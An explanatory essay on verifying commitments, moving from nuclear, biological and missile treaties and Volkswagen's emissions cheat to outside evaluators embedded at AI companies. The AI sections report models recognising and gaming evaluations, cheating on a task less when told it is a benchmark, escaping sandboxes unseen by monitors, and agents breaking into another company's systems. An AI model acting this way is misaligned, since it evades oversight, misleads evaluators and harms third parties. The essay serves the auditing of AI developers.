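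A right of access can also produce evidence when the inspected party refuses access. In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and satellite images suggested hidden waste stores. The agency demanded a "special inspection", which its older agreements allow at undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and the IAEA's board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council. Inspectors never got in, but other governments learned from the refusal that North Korea had something it did not want them to see.

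The IAEA has hardly ever used its right to demand special inspections. Robert Kelley, a former inspector, counts only two minor exceptions in about fifty years, in North Korea and Romania, and argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the agency has in practice forfeited the right. Such a demand amounts to an accusation and can start a diplomatic crisis, so the agency asks for voluntary "transparency visits" instead. These can resolve a question quietly, but a country can decline them. A checker can avoid this problem by using its strongest rights routinely, whether or not it suspects the party being checked, so that a visit doesn't have to imply an accusation.

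Wide access also helps honest agents. When Iraq began to cooperate in 2003, the IAEA thoroughly documented that the country no longer had a nuclear programme, which visits to declared sites alone could not have shown. The United States and its allies still invaded. South Africa had also opened its sites, in 1993, but it had already dismantled its bombs and destroyed most of the records. Kelley therefore advises countries not to destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it. For an AI company, that would mean keeping the logs of tests and training runs for as long as an auditor might want them.

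### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It set up no inspectorate and did not require members to declare their laboratories. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and promptly broke it. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make vaccines and medicines while developing weapons from diseases such as anthrax and plague. At its height, Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people.

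In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible for years. In 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had admitted the military's role, an American-led team went to the city and mapped where the victims had been on one particular day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The team needed only maps, interviews and weather records for its analysis, but it could not have done the work without permission to visit.

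Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, had defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the programme. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up and kept them out of some areas, but the visitors still saw equipment that a vaccine maker would hardly need, designed for testing germs in aerosols. A later agreement allowed for visits to Russian military laboratories, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s before any of those laboratories had been seen.

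An inspectorate would have made the deception harder but might not have uncovered it, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also make anthrax. A crew can clean it between uses. Inspectors would have learned more by asking why a vaccine institute needed so much capacity and by talking to staff in private. AI inspectors have a similar problem, since a computing cluster looks much the same whether it is training a model to design medicines or to break into banks.

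Since 1987 the convention's members have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many don't send one. Members write the declarations themselves, and the early Soviet ones left out the weapons programme.

### The INF Treaty

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by June 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. They relied on several forms of access at once:

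| Access | What it made visible | What it missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange of data on missiles, launchers and bases, updated every six months | A baseline to compare with everything else | Anything left off the lists |
| Short-notice visits to listed sites, 20 a year at first | Banned missiles at those sites | Sites never listed |
| Permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory in each country | Anything leaving the factory that was large enough to be a banned missile | Production elsewhere |
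| Satellites, and a ban on hiding missiles from them | Activity in the open, at listed and unlisted sites | Whatever was under a roof |

For a short-notice visit, the inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after they had flown in. The hosts had to get them there within nine hours, and the site's staff had to stop moving missiles out soon after it was named. Neither side could rely on preparing just one clean base for visitors.

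The factory monitoring solved a problem that satellites could not. The plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, made a legal long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched the exits day and night. They could measure any vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20, X-ray suspicious loads and open eight missile canisters a year. Soviet inspectors did a similar job outside a rocket motor plant in Utah, and neither group needed to go inside the plant it monitored.

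Someone who wanted to keep banned missiles would therefore have needed a secret factory, a secret base and crews who trained out of sight of satellites. That would have been possible, but it would have taken far more money and effort than leaving the missiles out of a declaration.

The lists still omitted some missiles. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23s, one of the banned types, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have some too. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before signing the treaty, while the United States accused it of bad faith for not mentioning them. Inspectors had been visiting Soviet bases in East Germany for almost two years without finding these missiles, because they belonged to the East German army and were not on the Soviet list.

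If a pledge outlasts the right to check it, the parties eventually have to rely on trust again. The ban on the missiles was permanent, but the right to inspect expired in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and there were no inspectors to help settle the argument. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

### Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory and on the road

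An agent that can recognise a check may pass it even if the inspector examines the right thing. For example, to test a car's emissions, a laboratory runs it on rollers through a sequence of speeds. The sequence must be the same every time for results to be comparable, and regulators publish it so that manufacturers know what to design for.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise a laboratory emissions test. It tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. A car whose wheels are turning at motorway speed while nobody steers is probably on rollers. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls at full strength. On the road it turned them down, and the cars released much more nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that damage the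 lungs and help to form smog.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in the back of three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, paid for the work, which cost well under $100,000. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Passat, had passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit, so meeting it on the road was evidently possible.

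Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled the cars to update their software. California's regulator tested them again, found that they still polluted too much, and rejected the company's explanations. In September 2015, with approval of its 2016 diesel models at stake, Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

Road tests are much less precise than laboratory tests, since traffic, hills and weather all affect the result, but they are precise enough to detect a fifteenfold excess. A regulator can keep the laboratory test for comparing cars and use a road test to check whether the laboratory results reflect actual driving. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017.

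### AI models that recognise tests

Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* uses the Volkswagen scandal to show how hard it is to verify the safety of even a fairly simple product. Like Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests, AI models can recognise many of the tests that companies give them. They often write out their reasoning before they act, and during a safety test they may write that the situation looks artificial.

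Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements of this and related abilities in December 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the study (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). This figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or whether it then behaved differently.

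Reading a model's written reasoning is a little like reading the camp's folder, because a monitor sees only what the model wrote down. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier models had only managed problems that would take about six minutes.

The institute asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments meant to confine them, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 was tested with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

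Unlike Volkswagen's cars, AI models don't always behave better in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in one of OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The test measured whether a model heeds warnings it comes across while working. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones.

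This may be because the models often misjudged the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that it should heed warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. In a further experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model what the test measured made a significant difference, but telling it that it was in a test did not. They could only roughly match test cases to real ones, and nobody can repeat the comparison without OpenAI's logs.

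A small experiment on a newer model found something closer to the Volkswagen pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

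The comparison with Volkswagen is also limited because Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to deceive regulators, whereas none of these studies suggests that an AI company trained a model to behave better in tests. But the checker faces the same problem, because a model's score on a test it recognises may not predict what it will do elsewhere. A company could also cheat more directly by deceptively choosing which model to show its auditors, a possibility Brundage mentions. An auditor can guard against this by computing a digital fingerprint of the model it tested and comparing it with the fingerprint of the model that customers are using.

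A road test is harder to build for AI. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes giving models real tasks from past use, with another model imitating the responses of the software tools. Inconsistencies in those imitations can still reveal that the task is a test. OpenAI also monitors models during real work, but a monitor can miss misbehaviour, and a rare failure may take a long time to appear. The artificial tests are still useful for comparing models, since models that scored better on them also tended to behave better in real use.

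Companies could at least publish both results, as the West Virginia researchers did. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, signs inside Mythos 5.2 suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

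### Managed access

The main objection to wide access is that inspectors will see things unrelated to the pledge. A rival could use a chemical company's recipes, and a hostile state could use the layout of a military base. The danger is real. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, which had long complained of spying.

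Governments that favour inspecting others often raise this objection when they would be inspected themselves. During the INF negotiations, the United States proposed inspections of any suspect site, then backed away when the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept, because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same right in America. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats.

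The best reply is managed access, in which inspectors can go wherever they need to but the host can limit what they see there. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most detailed rules. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also insist that inspectors test samples only for banned chemicals and related substances, so that they don't learn what else the samples contain. If the host keeps something out of sight, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a breach.

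The host can also let inspectors choose a limited number of rooms. Suppose a building has 40 rooms, and two contain evidence of a breach. If the inspectors choose 10 at random, they have a 44% chance of entering at least one of the two, and if they choose 20, the chance is 76%. If the host chooses the rooms, the chance may be zero, as it was with the weeded folder. A limit on how much inspectors see is therefore safer to accept than a limit on which parts they see.

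Sometimes a machine can examine an item so that the inspector doesn't have to see it. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on ways to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without revealing the weapon's design. A detector took the measurements inside a closed system, and the inspector saw only a green or red light. This protects the design well, but the host has to trust that the system doesn't leak information, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged it to show green.

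Managed access has its own weaknesses. In a challenge inspection, the host can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site. The inspectors can watch the exits in the meantime, but people inside could be cleaning up evidence. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so its strongest inspection right, like the IAEA's special inspections, has gone largely unused. But routine visits to declared chemical plants are common, and Brundage cites them as evidence that inspectors can work without giving away trade secrets.

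AI companies also have secrets worth protecting, including model weights and training methods, and the same distinction applies to them. Hiding a detail that doesn't bear on the pledge does the principal little harm, but the check fails if a company can hide evidence of a breach. OpenAI's agreement with the evaluator Apollo Research draws roughly this line. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from the published report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

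## Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators have gained more access to AI companies since 2023. At first, they mostly tested finished models. Later they read some of the companies' confidential evidence, and in 2026 a few of them began working in the companies' offices. METR, the nonprofit that both Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen as an evaluator, has done all three and has described many of the terms it accepted.

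### Testing finished models

In the oldest arrangement, a developer lets an evaluator use a model around the time of its release. The evaluator agrees not to disclose confidential details, gives the model hard tasks and reports how well it did. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports of this kind from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their Chinese developers let anyone download, so METR could test them without a partnership.

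Companies give METR access to their models and free use of them for these tests, so it has to convince them that it can keep their secrets. METR (2026) describes giving each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even with colleagues who know which model it is. Only the people working on an evaluation can open its private copy of the code. Companies have some reason to worry, because in August 2026 METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

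These tests are more convincing when a model completes a dangerous task than when it fails, because a failure may only mean that the evaluator lacked the time or tools to bring out the model's full abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often have limited access to a model, limited information about it and little time, which makes their results less reliable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

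OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluations typically test into three kinds: whether a model can do something, how well a safeguard resists attack, and how models compare. An evaluator could settle all of these without learning whether the company had kept its promises on matters such as who must approve a release. A developer can also decline to be evaluated. In September 2026, Anthropic chose not to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

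### Reviewing a company's case that its models are safe

Anthropic argues in published reports that the risk from its models is low, and METR reviewed these reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. According to METR's summary, the evidence in the first report included test results, trials with deliberately flawed models and the behaviour of models already in use.

METR can also see some of what the public can't. For its March 2026 review, METR (2026) read Anthropic's full report and assessed the redactions, the passages removed before publication. It considered how much Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons, which gave readers of the public version a second opinion on the redactions.

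In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey showed little because the sample was small and the questions were crude. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

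METR's review judged separately whether a claim is true and whether the company has shown it to be true, two questions that readers easily confuse. METR also prepared an updated review reflecting the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, but told readers to rely on the original. If readers relied on the updated version, a company could submit a report with serious faults, correct them using the reviewer's comments, and end up with a favourable review.

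This kind of review tests a company's argument about its models. The company still decides which risks to write about and supplies most of the evidence, so the reviewer, much like the parent reading the camp's folder of deliveries, relies largely on what the party being checked chooses to show.

### Four companies in one exercise

In February 2026 METR began a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered how the companies used AI internally between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not they were about to release anything. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the steps:

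1. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw written reasoning. It also supplied confidential information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week early but had no right to approve it.

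METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval, so the right to publish without it was an improvement. But METR also listed the concessions it had made. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave without the public being told. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that weren't particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

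The most serious of these problems is the right to leave silently. If a fifth company had joined, read an alarming private report about itself and withdrawn, the public report would have looked the same. A simple remedy is to announce the participants on the first day, so that anyone can notice if one is missing at the end.

METR attributed some of its caution to its need for good relationships with the companies. It could lose access to the next model by reporting bad news. Losing a fee is not the issue, because METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Paying evaluators from a common pool would not remove the pressure, because the companies would still control access.

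### The first visits

Evaluators first worked inside the companies on short visits with a narrow purpose. One METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

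The evaluators tested a safeguard thoroughly and found several weaknesses. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI later said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Evaluators also investigated an accident. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit looked into it, with six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave much of it to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

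### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed having outside evaluators work inside AI companies for longer periods. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that month that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Reuters reported in October that both companies, in the negotiations that followed, sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. On 14 October METR publicly asked developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on their access.

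Anthropic announced its terms the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* give the main ones:

- Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools and systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended.
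- METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval.
- Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, all of which are also off limits to METR.
- METR can describe the kind of redaction and say publicly whether it was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

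METR also says its report will describe the limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

This is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing, and in October METR was the only evaluator in it. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. The tiers make sense because a specialist in toxins doesn't need to read everything about a model's training. But even evaluators with a narrow question need the right to publish, because if SecureBio had to stay silent about a bad result,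 the public would hear only good ones from the first tier.

METR's terms allow it to test the models, the safeguards and the company's compliance with its own pledges. For example, a METR researcher could take a rule from Anthropic's safety framework, find the records showing how staff applied it, and ask the people involved. It is less clear whether METR will do this. It has published proposals for studying misaligned behaviour inside AI companies, whether agents there could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, but none of these is a systematic check of whether a company keeps its pledges.

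### What a redaction hides

Most companies have legitimate secrets, so readers need to know how to interpret a redacted report. Suppose evaluators examine 100 companies and find a serious problem at 20. Ten of those 20 remove the finding from the published report, and 40 companies where the evaluators found no problem remove trade secrets.

If evaluators can't mention redactions, the public sees 90 reports that look clean, but 10 of them (about 11%) omit a problem. If evaluators state in each report whether the company has removed anything, readers can trust the 40 complete reports and suspect the other 50, 10 of which (20%) omit a problem. If evaluators can also say whether a redaction affects their conclusions, readers can identify those 10.

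OpenAI's summer pilot was like the first case. Anthropic's October terms for METR are much closer to the last case, though they allow redactions only in certain categories. A separate METR study shows why permission to discuss a redaction isn't always enough.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR used internal data and interviews to examine how fast AI was improving at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

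Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason to keep the causes of the speed-up secret, but the secrecy leaves readers with a number they can't verify. A second evaluator could help by reading the full evidence under the same secrecy rules and publishing only whether it agreed with METR.

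Even with the redactions, readers learned things they could not have learned from Anthropic's own publications. METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's Ajeya Cotra also thought the company had already crossed its safety framework's threshold for accelerating AI progress (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

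METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to prove Cotra right, and the framework lets Anthropic decide whether it has crossed the threshold. But if Anthropic decided it had not, it would now have to explain why, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. An evaluator can thus put pressure on a company to keep a pledge without formally auditing compliance.

### OpenAI's four agreements

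On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a first phase of embedded evaluation with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI described the work as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. The terms differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Extent | Contact with staff | What it can publish |
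| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Its findings, without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
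| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in a model's training | One large training run at first | On agreed terms | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
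| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | A continuing collaboration | Works alongside OpenAI's researchers | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's staff |

Apollo has the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage OpenAI's models to undermine their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect any reasoning behind it.

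METR's first project at OpenAI tests a model, and the two have provisionally agreed that METR will also assess a monitoring system. Transluce examines the tests themselves, which is useful because a weak test can make every model look safe. Goodfire's work will probably help OpenAI find faults, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to consulting than auditing. thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

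Apollo can suggest OpenAI staff to interview, but OpenAI decides whom to authorise. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer therefore couldn't report a problem to them without the company's knowledge. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service its staff use.

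Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a team skipped a safety test in March. Apollo could look for the missing test record, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having a rumour or misunderstanding published. But if Apollo can't get the records, OpenAI can keep an accurate account out of the report by refusing to confirm it.

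OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If OpenAI cites security, Apollo may be unable to tell whether that is the real reason, so the rule needs someone who can enforce it. A person both sides trust, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could review the withheld material and decide whether OpenAI may withhold it.

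### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December 2026, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving Apollo's evaluators the promised access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Meinke said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering only one part of one model's training: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. Outside experts told the news site TechCrunch that Apollo couldn't credibly judge from that part whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend.

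Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

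Nightingale sided with Apollo. Its researchers wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient for what Apollo had to assess, and that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Neither Apollo nor OpenAI has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. The talks were still under way when Infobae published its report on 5 December.

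Both accounts of the access could be accurate. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run must contain an enormous amount of material, but it is only part of how the company trains its models. Whether access to that run is enough depends on the claim being checked. If Apollo finds that the run rewarded a model for undermining its developers, it can reject the claim that training did not encourage such behaviour. If it finds nothing, it can vouch only for that run, because the model could have learned the behaviour at another stage. Apollo also can't learn much from a single run about how models behave during internal use.

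OpenAI has a weaker case that it kept Altman's promise. The evaluators could speak only to approved staff and couldn't read the company's messages, restrictions that employees don't usually face. Transluce said from the start that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, accused the company of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise".

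OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It may do so, and it had no legal obligation to start. But the November terms don't provide what Altman promised in September. Anthropic's agreement with METR suggests that a company can give broader access while keeping some secrets, though METR's first report under that agreement will better show how it works in practice.

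Meinke's complaint helped anyone relying on the assessment, because it revealed a disagreement that might otherwise have come out months later, or never. Contracts should explicitly allow evaluators to say publicly that their access is too narrow. The company can then reply, as Chen did, without treating the statement as a breach of trust.

### Whether six people are enough

When Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Global Security Mag collected comments from people who sell security services. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR to the inspectors that regulators station in big banks, and Krell pointed out that those inspectors work in larger teams, rotate their staff and draw on decades of experience. Six newcomers might spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information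 Security welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

How likely six evaluators are to find misbehavior by reading transcripts depends on how common it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 transcripts of its work. Evaluators who read 3,000 transcripts at random have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, whether the company has a million transcripts or a billion. At ten minutes per transcript, six people could read that many in about two weeks. If the model misbehaves in only one of every 100,000 transcripts, six people who did nothing but read for four months would get through about 24,000 and have roughly a 21% chance of seeing a case.

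A small team can measure common problems quite well, as long as it draws its own sample from the complete records and can recognise misbehaviour. For rare problems, it has to search instead of sampling, and AI agents can help by flagging suspicious transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, found that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A team that relies on them should also read a random sample of the transcripts they didn't flag, to check for problems they missed.

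A team of six can't test a biological safeguard, inspect the security of model weights, study training data and interview hundreds of staff in one season. The work outside the company is growing too. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes an assessment that METR and other independent groups are struggling to keep up with developers' safety claims and with requests for evaluations. A small team should therefore choose a few questions itself, rotate them unpredictably and say which ones it left out.

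### What to publish when access is too narrow

An evaluator without enough access may be tempted to publish only that it "found no evidence" of a problem, and many readers would take that to mean the company had passed.

The evaluator should publish "cannot tell" as its answer to the original question, then give the narrower answer that its evidence supports. Apollo, for example, might report that it found no rewards for undermining developers in a sample of a given size from one reinforcement learning run, and that it couldn't judge the rest of the model's training. Its agreement already allows for something like this, since each of its two reports will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

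Readers also need a record of what the evaluator asked for and when, what it received, and why any request was refused. With this record, readers can tell whether the evaluator ran out of time or the company denied it access. Evaluators at other companies can also cite the record as a precedent when they negotiate. If a company objects that even the name of a dataset reveals something, the evaluator could describe the request in general terms, such as "records of an earlier stage of training".

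The contract should fix the publication date before the work begins. Otherwise, a company can respond to every request with a promise to consider it, and the evaluator will keep postponing its report in the hope that the company will agree. If the date arrives while the two sides are still negotiating, the evaluator can publish what it has and add to it later.

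## Checking work inside an organisation

Executives who sign a pledge can find it hard to know whether their employees are carrying it out. Unlike outside evaluators, they don't have to negotiate for access, but they have little time to use it, and their staff write most of what they read. The camp director has the same difficulty. The director can enter the kitchen at any hour, open any cupboard and read any invoice, and may still not know about the bottle of peanut oil, because there is a whole camp to run and the cooks would rather report good news.

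### Admiral Rickover's reactors

Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than thirty years, until 1982. In May 1979, two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a congressional subcommittee asked him how he kept his reactors safe. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, Rickover (1979) replied that he was responsible for 153 reactors, most of them in submarines, and that he had no simple trick. But he described, then and later, how he found out what his people were doing.

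Management experts recommended that five to seven people report to one boss, but Rickover (1982) said in *Doing a Job*, a speech at Columbia University, that about forty reported directly to him. Captains of nuclear ships, heads of laboratories and schools, and his representatives at factories and shipyards all had to write to him about their problems in plain English, with no manager in between to soften the news. His magazine article *In Government Management* adds that they had to say what they were doing about each problem and what help they needed from him.

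Rickover's representatives at the contractors' sites wrote to him every week, for his eyes only, and people called them "Rickover's spies", according to the foreword to Duncan's authorised history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990). He wanted them to keep their distance from the contractors' staff. Yang's *Rickover's Lessons* quotes him telling one representative not to dine with the staff, or even let their dogs make friends. Rickover didn't keep that distance himself. In 1985 the Secretary of the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines.

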